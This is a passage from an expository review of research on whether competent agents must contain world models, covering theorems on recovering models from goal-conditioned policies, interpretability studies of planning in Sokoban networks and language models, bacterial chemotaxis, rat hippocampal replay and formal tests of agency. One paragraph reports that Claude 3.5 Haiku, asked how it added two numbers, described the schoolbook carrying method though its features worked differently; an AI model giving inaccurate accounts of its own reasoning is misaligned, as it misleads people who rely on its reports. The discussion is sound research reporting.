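To test their method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions, training ten agents separately for each amount. They then recovered each agent's model with a simpler algorithm that has the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures.

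More experience made the agents competent at deeper goals and the recovered models more accurate. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 after 500 steps to 0.034 after 10,000. All the agents failed some goals completely, so their worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The algorithm still recovered models whose average error fell with goal depth at about the rate the theorem would predict. This suggests that low average regret may be enough to recover an accurate model in practice.

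A weakness of the experiment is that its agents already contained explicit models, since they estimated the environment's probabilities from experience and planned with the results. The recovery algorithm saw only the agents' choices, so it passed a fair test of whether it can find a model that exists. The experiment did not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

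The other weakness is that the errors are large compared with the probabilities. The probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. If the reported averages cover all 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, as the description suggests, guessing zero every time would give an average error of 0.05. Only the better-trained agents yielded models more accurate than that.

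### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that an observer can still recover a world model from an agent that sometimes chooses at random if the failure rate is below one half, although the random choices make the recovered model less accurate. The observer looks for the value of *k* at which "on" becomes the more likely first press.

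The limit of one half excludes an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its first press. Any ten attempts produce either at most six hot results or more than six, so this agent succeeds half the time. That is at least half the best possible rate for every *k*, but its presses reveal nothing. For agents below the limit, with *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501.

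Cifuentes then extends the result to agents that observe only part of the environment's state, and even to agents for which all states look the same. For example, an agent in a closed box with the two buttons and no thermometer does best to calculate which way of achieving the goal is more likely, make the corresponding first press, and then press buttons at random. Random pressing will eventually produce ten presses of "on" in a mild room, each with a 0.6 chance of making the room hot, so a thermometer would not improve the agent's chances. The agent has to know the 0.6 figure in advance, but may never find out whether it succeeded.

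Cifuentes calls this result "somewhat counterintuitive" and explains that it holds because the goals refer to the real states of the environment, although the agent sees only observations, and because they have no deadline. If goals referred only to observations, an agent whose observations never changed would not need to know any of the room's probabilities. If slow success counted for less than fast success, random pressing might no longer be optimal and the theorem might fail.

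Cifuentes further reduces the number of goals that the agent must handle by showing that goals joining only two sequences of results are enough. By comparison, a goal that offers a choice between "at most six hot results out of ten" and "more than six" joins 1,024 sequences, 848 for the first option and 176 for the second. In the example room, a two-sequence goal might offer a choice between making the room hot 17 times in a row and having it stay mild 10 times in a row. An optimal agent would choose the run of 17 hot results but reject a run of 18, so an observer can infer that the probability of a hot result is between 0.591 and 0.601.

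This result gives high accuracy from simple goals, but it requires an agent to compare the chances of very unlikely events precisely. The chance of eighteen hot results in a row is about 1.02 in 10,000, and the chance of ten mild ones in a row is about 1.05 in 10,000. Few real agents could tell these chances apart. Cifuentes also proves a version for agents that have a failure rate below one half and may ignore differences this small.

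### Average regret and memory

Richens et al. and Cifuentes require the agent to do well at every goal in a set. Nayebi requires only that its average regret be low, and reduces each goal to a bet. If one side of a bet has a 90 per cent chance of winning and the agent takes the other, its regret is 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 0.89. An agent whose regret on such bets averages 0.05 can take the wrong side at most about 6 per cent of the time. If the two sides are almost equally likely to win, a wrong choice adds very little regret, so low regret is weak evidence of what the agent knows.

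Requiring only low average regret makes the result apply to more realistic agents, but such agents can be completely ignorant of some parts of their environment. For agents that observe the state completely, Nayebi bounds the average error of the recovered table. As goals get deeper, this bound never falls below the average regret, whereas Richens and colleagues' bound falls towards zero.

For environments with hidden states, Nayebi uses bets about future observations. For example, the agent might have to bet on whether a thermometer will read "hot" after it presses "on" twice, and then press "on" twice. Bets at even odds show only whether the agent considers an outcome more likely than not.

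To estimate the actual probability, the observer has to offer the same bet against lotteries with different known chances of winning, which serve the same purpose as the trader's varying prices. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error of the estimate is at most 0.05.

Nayebi also proves that an agent needs memory if its latest observation leaves out something important. Suppose an agent visits two cold houses equally often. An earlier press of "on" warmed the room in the house with normal wiring, while two earlier presses failed in the house with reversed wiring. The agent has to bet on whether pressing "on" again will warm the room. The chance is 90 per cent with normal wiring, and about 1 per cent given the two failures. If the agent remembers only the present temperature, it must use the same bet or mixture of bets in both houses, and its regret averages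 at least 0.44. An agent with lower regret must distinguish the two histories in its memory.

Nayebi calls such memory belief-like because it must preserve the differences in past experience that matter to confident predictions. A memory that records "normal" or "reversed" does this, and so does one that stores every past observation. The theorem does not require the memory to hold exact probabilities or to update them by Bayes' rule.

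### Modularity and convergence

Two further results of Nayebi's are closer to the claim that agents share a structure. One concerns an agent whose tests fall into separate groups, such as bets about a heater and bets about a door lock. If each group makes up a fixed share of the tests and contains confident bets that depend on the agent's history, an agent with low regret must remember the distinctions that each group requires. Nayebi calls this informational modularity.

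This is much weaker than the modularity in Wentworth's statement of the agent-like structure problem, which requires parts that interact only through narrow channels. The agent in this example might need to remember whether the heater's wiring is normal or reversed and whether the lock turns left or right. A single number from 1 to 4 could record which of the four combinations holds. The memory would then keep every necessary distinction without separate parts for the heater and the lock.

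A similar argument shows that memory must register any change in conditions that reverses a confident bet. Nayebi compares variables that track such changes to emotions, which also affect many kinds of behaviour at once, but does not claim that these agents feel anything.

The other result gives conditions under which two agents' memories must match. Both agents must face the same distribution of tests and histories, and their regret must approach zero. The tests must distinguish any two histories that call for different confident bets, and neither agent may remember any distinction that these bets do not require. The two memories then correspond one to one, although their labels may differ. For example, one agent might store 0 for normal wiring and 1 for reversed wiring, while the other uses the opposite labels.

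The conditions limit what this implies about agents in general. People remember many things they never need, such as the colour of the wallpaper in a house they once visited, so their memories would not correspond one to one with those of a minimal controller. Bacteria and chess programs face entirely different tests, so the theorem gives no reason to expect their memories to match. Even if two agents' memories match, the theorem concerns only which distinctions they store, and they may store and act on those distinctions through different mechanisms.

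Other extensions still assume that the agent observes everything. Nayebi includes *Affordances enable partial world modeling with LLMs*, by Khetarpal, Comanici, Richens and colleagues (2026), among them.

### Whether the goals make the conclusion too easy

Harwood and colleagues object that the class of goals in the 2025 theorem "feels unnatural". They argue that succeeding at these goals is equivalent to modelling the environment's individual transition probabilities. One such goal would be for a heater to make a room hot at most six times in ten attempts, which is not what people want from a heater. This goal is in effect a question about the figure of 0.6, so it is unsurprising that an agent that answers many such questions correctly has information about that figure. Nayebi's tests are even more direct, because the agent only has to predict the result of a fixed series of actions.

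The objection would matter less if ordinary goals had the same effect, but a small number of them may not. Suppose a heater has a dial with the settings "cold", "mild" and "hot". On "cold" it stays off, on "hot" it stays on, and on "mild" it follows the thermostat rule. Each rule is best for its setting in the example room, so the heater is optimal at three goals. It needs no record of the room's probabilities, and an observer who knows that the rules are optimal learns only which action is better in each state.

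Richens and colleagues reply in part that their proof does not need every goal their definition covers. Competence at a small, simple set is enough, and other sets of tasks would probably work as well. Their maintenance robot also shows that people do set either-or goals. If the robot often had to choose between repairs of varying difficulty and searches for engineers at varying distances, its choices would reveal much about its chances of success.

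Varying prices could also make an ordinary task informative, as they did for the trader. Suppose an owner pays 1 dollar if a cold room is mild at the next reading, and the fuel for one press of "on" has a different price each day. If an agent makes the right decision at every price, its choices reveal the probability of 0.9, even though it never looks more than one step ahead. Deep goals matter in the 2025 theorem because repeated attempts allow fine comparisons between probabilities. Varying prices also allow such comparisons, so an agent may need accurate information about its environment even if all its goals are immediate.

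Whether competence requires a world model therefore depends less on the number of goals than on whether small differences in probability change the best action. They matter for the fuel decision but not for the dial with three settings. Nayebi accepts that what is necessary depends on the tasks, since no theorem can prove that an agent must make a distinction that is irrelevant to its goals. With a single fixed reward, for instance, the optimal policy carried only three bits of information about the example room.

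The 2025 theorem also covers fewer systems than its title might suggest, and it does not apply to Brooks's simple robots. It requires an agent that accepts new goals as inputs, which excludes thermostats, bacteria and ordinary chess programs, whose goals are more or less fixed. It also requires that actions can lead from every state to every other, which excludes environments where the agent can die or break something beyond repair. Finally, the agent must be competent from its first action, so one that enters an unfamiliar house and learns by trial and error does not qualify until it has learned enough.

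### A recoverable model and a used one

Richens and colleagues prove that a policy encodes a world model, but they state explicitly that they do not prove the agent uses this model for any particular purpose, such as planning. An observer may therefore be able to recover a table of probabilities from an agent that never uses one.

For example, suppose a device has a list of first presses for the eleven goals that involve ten attempts in a mild room. The entry is "off" for *k* from 0 to 5 and "on" for *k* from 6 to 10. After the first press, the device presses buttons at random, like the optimal policy in Cifuentes's proof. The device is optimal at all eleven goals, and the observer can recover 0.6 from the point where the list changes from "off" to "on". The list contains information about the room, but the device does not use it to choose its later presses or predict their effects. Longer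 lists for the other transitions would let the observer recover the whole table in the same way.

No such list could cover every goal. The room has six combinations of state and action, so there are 1,296 possible sequences of four. An either-or goal can join any set of these sequences, which gives 2¹²⁹⁶ goals, or about 10³⁹⁰, and greater depths give far more. An agent that is competent at all of them must calculate its answers. The most compact method may be to store the room's transition probabilities and work out each answer from them. This would fit Altair's argument from description length, but neither Richens and colleagues nor Cifuentes proves it, because their theorems place no limit on a policy's length.

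The recovered table can also differ from the agent's own view of its environment. The algorithm produces an estimate for any policy, but only the agent's competence guarantees that the estimate is accurate. An agent with an excellent model might fail because it plans badly, and the algorithm could then miss what the agent knows. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm would recover a mistaken model if the agent's choices were nearly optimal according to that model. This result depends on assuming that the agent has a model, so it cannot be used to show that agents need one.

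These results support the architectural view's claim about world models more than its other claims. An agent that is competent at the right range of tasks must have information from which someone could predict the effects of its actions. That information counts as a world model in the broad sense, and the agent must have it whatever it is made of and however it was trained.

In the theorem, goals are inputs that someone else supplies, and the agent has to respond to them well. The theorem does not show that an agent must store a goal between steps or have any goals of its own. A navigation program could meet the competence condition even if it has no destination until a user enters one.

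Search is also closer to an assumption than a conclusion, because a goal-conditioned policy with a low failure rate already nearly meets Wentworth's definition of a search process, one action at a time. No one has proved that such a policy must contain a separate part that does the searching, or that this part must consult a world model stored elsewhere. If Flint's planner accepted goals as inputs and chose well enough, an observer could recover the room's table from the planner's first presses, even though the planner's memory would contain only observations and a partly adjusted plan.

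## What has been found inside trained networks and organisms

The theorems do not show how a capable system organises its information, or whether it uses that information to plan. Researchers can investigate both questions by looking inside the system. In a neural network, they can read every internal number, or activation, as the network runs. They can also change an activation to see whether the behaviour changes, which is much harder to do in an animal.

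### A network that plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid with walls until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in world model or planning procedure. The network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of an 8-by-8 grid, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move. Networks of this type solve more puzzles when given extra time before moving, which suggests planning but could have another cause.

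Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models that predict some fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The probes needed only the 32 numbers stored for that square, and they did far better than probes that received the board instead of the activations.

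When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate.

To test whether these activations affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a pattern to the first square of the long route, pointing along that route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per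 cent of the first set and pushed the box the long way in 80.6 per cent of the second. Patterns from random probes had the same effects in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. Walking results varied enormously between random probes, so the box result is the stronger evidence.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues had reported signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing network in 2024, but did not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

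### How the network extends a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure in a similar network trained on 10-by-10 boards. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and they found that 59 of them record future movements. A high number in a "push right" channel, for example, means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right.

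Suppose a box stands four squares to the left of a target, with clear floor between them. In a simplified version of the procedure, the network first marks "push right" on the box's square and on the square just before the target. Its weights then copy each mark to a neighbouring square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two halves of the route meet. Weaker weights copy marks into the channels for other directions, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. If a wall blocks the way, the network puts a negative number there, which the same weights carry back along the route, erasing the marks. Where two routes would push a box in different directions, the marks suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

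When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels carried from one step to the next, the network's puzzle-solving rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen path channels. They found the same mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They also used their account to improve the network, which solved a 40-by-40 puzzle after they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4.

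This network has a counterpart to each part of the proposed architecture. The weights that copy marks encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of a world model. Some channels record where the targets are, and the network extends, erases and selects routes, which amounts to a search. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that some trained networks do pursue goals by internal reasoning.

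But the parts are not separate in Wentworth's sense. The same weights encode the knowledge about pushes and carry out the search, and the same channels hold the plan and an estimate of its value. In this respect the network resembles Flint's planner more than the engineer's controller. It also accepts only a narrow range of goals. A target can be anywhere on the board, but there is no way to give the network the goal of trapping a box in a corner.

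Even the agent's preference for short routes has no obvious location in the network. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for each step, but the path channels do not record a route's length. The agent usually chooses the shorter route because the two halves of that route meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

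A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse that ended in "grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had trained a second network to translate the model's activations into features, which each tend to respond to a single concept. A feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The planned rhyme had therefore influenced the words leading up to it as well as the last word.

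The researchers then injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into a sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so nobody outside the company can reproduce it.

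Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference between a model's activations after lines that rhyme with, say, "sick" and after lines that rhyme with "pain". They added this difference at a single token near the end of the first line, and most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. In another test, they hid the first line, deleted the last word of the second and had the model replace it. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal in models of this kind, even at 1 billion parameters.

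Changing a model's rhyme by altering its activations at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning. That word determines the rhyme, so the change is much like giving the model a different first line. A model that did not use the rhyme until the end of the second line, and only then retrieved it from the first, would respond in the same way.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished these possibilities by comparing the last word of a couplet's first line with the line break that follows it. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and found that, in the largest model from each of three families, the probes could predict the coming rhyme much better from the activations at the line break than from those just after it. They then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63 per cent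 of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in any layer of Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models continued to rely on the last word, even though the line break also carried information about the rhyme.

The Gemma figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with twenty samples each, and could plausibly be from 48 to 78 per cent. That uncertainty is too small to explain the contrast with the other two models. Ma and Rui also traced about 90 per cent of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, components that move information between token positions.

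Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard, by which a model plans only if its representation of a future word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words before it. In one test, the model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To answer "an accountant", it had to choose "an" before writing "accountant".

In tests of Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Switching off this model's features for words such as "accountant" made it less likely to choose "an". When smaller models had chosen wrongly, making the same features five times as strong often corrected them, whereas strengthening random features did not.

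The same models mostly failed the stricter test when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The researchers then removed the last word from the second lines written with and without the alteration, and had the altered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme equally often in each, so the line written with the alteration led up to that rhyme no better than the original did. The models seemed to start the second line with little planning, detect when it was nearly finished, and then retrieve the rhyme from the first line.

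This appears to conflict with the finding that every model restored its original rhymes. Models may prepare for a rhyme only a few words in advance, which could explain the conflict. Hanna and Ameisen found a few cases of this, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night". A line that ends in "in the" suggests "night" even to a reader who has not seen the first line.

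These models are small by current standards, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size. The tests also cover only plans that a model forms in its activations. A model that writes out its reasoning can make a plan in words and then follow it.

### How far probing can mislead

In two of Ma and Rui's three largest models, the information that probes found at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme. Similarly, if a heater is jammed on, its casing gets warmer as the room does. Someone could work out the room's temperature from the casing, but that information doesn't affect how the heater runs.

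A model can also contain information about its future outputs without planning them. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that can only write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's output many steps ahead, but the model only has to add 2 each time.

Even when a network uses the information, a probe may not locate it accurately. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues compared changes to the channels they had identified with changes based on probes. Changing the channels for the agent's own movements altered its next action as intended 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the probe-based changes. For box movements, the figures were 86.3 and 82.5 per cent. The probes had partly relied on channels that correlated with the plan but did not cause the behaviour.

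Probes can also miss information that a network contains. In networks trained on the board game Othello, probes work better when they classify discs by whether they belong to the player about to move than when they classify them as black or white. A poor result may only mean that the researcher's categories for the board differ from those the network uses.

Changing activations is a better test of cause, but a network may respond to activations that it would never produce on its own. To alter the rhymes, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied some features by −3 and others by 7, values they chose by trial and error. The best evidence combines an intervention with an explanation of how the network normally produces the activation, as in the work on Sokoban.

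### Accurate predictions from shallow rules

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead tested what a network learns easily after its original training. A network that has learned the laws of motion should need only a few examples to learn another quantity that depends on those laws.

Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals and had to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the planet's and sun's masses, divided by the square of the distance between them.

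The network predicted the forces badly. Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula to describe its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found a different one each time. One formula was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. The same search found Newton's law in every sample when they applied it to the predictions of a comparison program that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

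The comparison isn't entirely fair, because calculating the force requires the planet's mass, which is very hard to infer from a list of positions. A light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. But the distance to the sun can be worked out from the positions, and three of the five formulas omit it, so missing information about mass explains only part of the failure.

The results for Othello suggest that such networks keep enough information about the board to predict legal moves and lose some of the rest. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on lists of moves from 20 million games, and about 90 per cent of the networks' preferred next moves were legal. When the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This is consistent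 with Nayebi's theorems, under which an agent needs to remember only the distinctions that its tests depend on.

Neither experiment contradicts the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the networks predicted sequences and did not have to choose actions to reach new goals. The results do show that a network can perform one task almost perfectly while having a very incomplete model of what produces the data.

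Claude 3.5 Haiku does arithmetic in a similarly piecemeal way. To add 36 and 59, it uses one set of features to estimate that the sum is near 92, and another, which works like a memorised table, to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

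*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) claims that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. It predicts that a task's rarity will affect language models more than people. For example, a model that plays chess well should do much worse if someone slightly changes the rules. This prediction is testable, but failure on rare tasks would not show that a model lacks a planner. The Sokoban network plans, yet Taufeeque and colleagues had to adjust its weights before it could solve a much larger puzzle.

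Two readers made a similar point in reply to *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*. One wrote that many shallow circuits could together encode a world model, and the other argued that many simple circuits working together may behave very differently from any one of them. If so, finding shallow rules in a single step of a model's processing reveals little about what the model can do over many steps.

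A third reader suggested why trained networks might differ from brains. Natural selection acts on a mutation's effects over a whole lifetime, so every time a general ability to learn helps, that counts in its favour. Training adjusts a network to do better on each example, which favours rules that work locally. A critic replied that natural selection also mostly produces narrow intelligence, and that the brains of humans and other clever animals are exceptions.

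### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

*E. coli* swims in nearly straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that turn it in a fairly random direction. It tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so its runs up a gradient last longer. This moves it towards food even though it cannot steer.

If runs up the gradient average 1.5 seconds and runs down it average 1 second, a cell swimming at 20 micrometres per second travels 30 micrometres up and 20 down in one such run each way. It gains 10 micrometres every 2.7 seconds, including the time for two tumbles, without comparing two directions.

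Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, showed that bacteria sense a chemical gradient by comparing concentrations over time, not between the two ends of the cell. They rapidly mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, into a solution with more or less of a chemical that attracts it. After mixing, the concentration was the same everywhere, so there was no gradient to detect. Yet cells moved to a higher concentration swam smoothly for a while, and cells moved to a lower one tumbled more.

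The cell uses proteins to make this comparison. Receptors on its surface control an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY. CheY with phosphate binds to the motors that turn the cell's filaments and makes the motors reverse, so the cell tumbles. When food molecules occupy more receptors, CheA becomes less active and the cell keeps swimming.

Other enzymes slowly add methyl groups to the receptors or remove them. When CheA is less active than usual, the receptors gain methyl groups, which gradually restores CheA's activity. The methyl groups therefore act as a record of recent concentrations, while the occupied receptors reflect the present one. Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal Comparisons in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that the cell in effect compares the past second with the three seconds before it.

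In *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Bacterial Chemotaxis through Integral Feedback Control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) identified this as integral feedback control, a known engineering design. The level of methyl groups works as a running total of past errors in CheA's activity, as the internal model principle requires for a constant disturbance, in this case the background concentration of food.

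This is a real internal structure, but it is far from a world model joined to a search process. The cell has no known map of where the food is, does not predict the results of a turn, and has no separate representation of food as a goal. Adler (1969), in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria*, reported that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, because they bind to the same receptors.

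### Routes ahead of a rat

Some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Researchers can estimate where the rat is by recording the activity of many of these place cells at once. In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal at a Decision Point*, Johnson and Redish (2007) did this while rats paused at a junction in a maze. The estimated position sometimes moved ahead of the rat, first along one arm of the maze and then along the other.

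*Hippocampal Place-Cell Sequences Depict Future Paths to Remembered Goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013) reports similar activity in rats exploring an open arena, two metres square, with 36 wells that could contain food. The rats alternated between searching for food in a well that was hard to predict and returning to a fixed "home" well. Before a rat set off, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path across the arena. These paths tended to lead to the home well when the rat was about to go there, and they resembled the route it then took.

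A bacterium's receptors respond only to the chemical concentration around it, whereas a rat's place cells can fire in sequences that represent places the rat has not yet reached. Researchers disagree about whether the rat uses these sequences to choose where to go.

Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, used stimulation to interrupt the brief bursts of activity in which many such sequences occur. The rats made more mistakes on choices that required them to remember where they had just been, but not on simpler ones. Rats that received the same stimulation slightly later learned normally. This shows that the bursts matter, but they might help the rat store memories rather than plan.

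Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) argue that replay serves memory storage in *Hippocampal Replay Reflects Specific Past Experiences Rather Than a Plan for Subsequent Choice*. Their rats chose among the arms of a maze as the rewarded arm changed. The replay sequences before each choice did not predict which arm a rat would take. They more often represented arms that had given a reward in the past or that the rat had not visited recently. Carey, Tanaka and van der Meer (2019) reported a result even harder to reconcile with planning in *Reward Revaluation Biases Hippocampal Replay Content Away from the Preferred Outcome*. They put food in one arm of a maze and water in the other. Hungry rats preferred the food but tended to replay the route to the water, and thirsty rats showed the opposite pattern.

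These findings do not rule out planning, because a planner also considers options it rejects. But if sequences can represent either the chosen route or a rejected one, recording them is not enough to show that they guide the rat's choice. The best test would be to change which route a sequence represents and see whether the rat's choice changes too. Bush and colleagues did this kind of test in the Sokoban network.

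In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) stimulated place cells that normally fired where a mouse received its reward. The mouse behaved as if it were there, licking for the reward in the wrong place. The content of place-cell activity can therefore affect behaviour, although the experiment changed where the mouse seemed to be rather than a route it might be considering.

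### Common structure or similar tasks

In both the Sokoban network and the rat's hippocampus, activity runs along possible routes before the agent or animal moves. This is probably because both have to find routes around obstacles in a layout that mostly stays the same, and a map on which activity can spread solves that problem well. The Sokoban network's designers also made such a map easier to learn by giving the network a separate set of numbers for each square of the board.

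That head start isn't the whole explanation, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with a different design and in a network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They note that nobody yet knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. All these tasks involve moving through a grid, so the results can't show whether networks with very different tasks would develop the same structure.

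*E. coli* also has to find food, but in a smooth gradient it only needs to compare concentrations over a few seconds. Like some engineered controllers, it keeps a running total of past errors because it has to cancel a constant background. This supports the idea that a task can force unrelated systems to share a structure, though this structure is much simpler than a planner.

The language models do not always use the same mechanism for the same task. Gemma-3-27B carries information about the rhyme forward to the line break, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B keep referring back to the last word of the first line. Nayebi's proof that low-regret agents converge allows for such differences.

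A single system can also use different mechanisms for different tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" with one circuit and complete couplets with another. They expect models to acquire planning abilities piecemeal, starting with the tasks most common in training, and see no sign of a single planner used for all tasks.

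## What each answer would mean for calling a physical system an agent

Several groups of researchers have built tests for whether a system is an agent. The tests use different kinds of evidence and give conflicting results for a thermostat.

### Comparing two kinds of description

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the intentional stance into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. An observer takes a record of what a system observed and did, and tries to explain it in two ways. A device description is a rule that links observations to actions. An agent description is a goal and a rate of mistakes, and it predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for that goal. The observer averages over many descriptions of each kind, treats the two kinds as equally likely at the start, and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

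In a test of this approach, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions predicted its moves using only its last move and whatever was in front of it, while the agent descriptions assumed it was heading for a balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves were over 200 million times as probable under the device descriptions. When it went straight to a balloon, they were about 900 times as probable under the agent descriptions. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a system without that goal would be unlikely to get there at all.

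In another run, the triangle headed towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It counted as a device if its goal had to stay the same, but as an agent if its goal could occasionally change. The classification therefore depends on which goals the observer allows.

Following Dennett, Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Their clearest example of an agent is a network from the Go program AlphaGo that chooses strong moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A system that only reacts can therefore easily pass a test that compares how simple the two descriptions are.

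The test needs someone to specify the system and its inputs and outputs in advance. It also has to penalise slow calculations, because if only the length of a description counts, a device description can include a general program that works out what an agent would do. The program adds a fixed number of bits, so the evidence for agency can never exceed a fixed amount, however long the record gets.

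### Changing what a system's actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make two further objections to this approach. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its policy is already so short that describing it by a goal could not make the description shorter. A record of behaviour also can't show whether a system pursues an outcome or produces it by accident, as when a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They therefore define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

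In one example, a mouse is on the middle of three icy squares. It can go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If someone changes the 0.9 to 0.1, left becomes the better choice, and the mouse switches if it learns of the change.

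The procedure takes a list of variables and the results of experiments that change the rule by which each variable responds to its causes. A variable counts as a decision if its rule changes in these experiments but stops changing once the variable's effects on everything else are cut off. The procedure then produces a diagram that labels the decisions and goals and groups them into agents.

An experimenter can test the metal strip using three variables: the current temperature, the position of the switch, and the temperature at the next reading. The experimenter records the strip's rule, which is "on" when the room is cold and "off" otherwise, then reverses the heater's wiring, waits a few weeks and records the rule again. The rule hasn't changed, and no other change to the heater alters it either, so the strip makes no decisions and is not an agent.

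Suppose the system also includes the engineer who makes the strip. When the engineer hears about the reversed wiring, they fit the contacts the other way round, and the rule reverses. If the experimenter disconnects the switch from the heater and repeats the experiment, the engineer has no reason to refit anything, so the rule stays the same. The switch position is therefore a decision, and the next temperature is its goal. Kenton and colleagues consider a heater that someone has altered to cool a room, and likewise conclude that a thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. They also say that the process of training a network is an agent, but that the trained network generally stops adapting and so is not.

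The labels depend on which variables are listed. Suppose someone adds the occupant's comfort, which is all the engineer cares about. If the occupant moves out, the engineer no longer has a reason to respond to the wiring, so the temperature was only a means to comfort. If comfort is left off the list, the temperature looks like the final goal.

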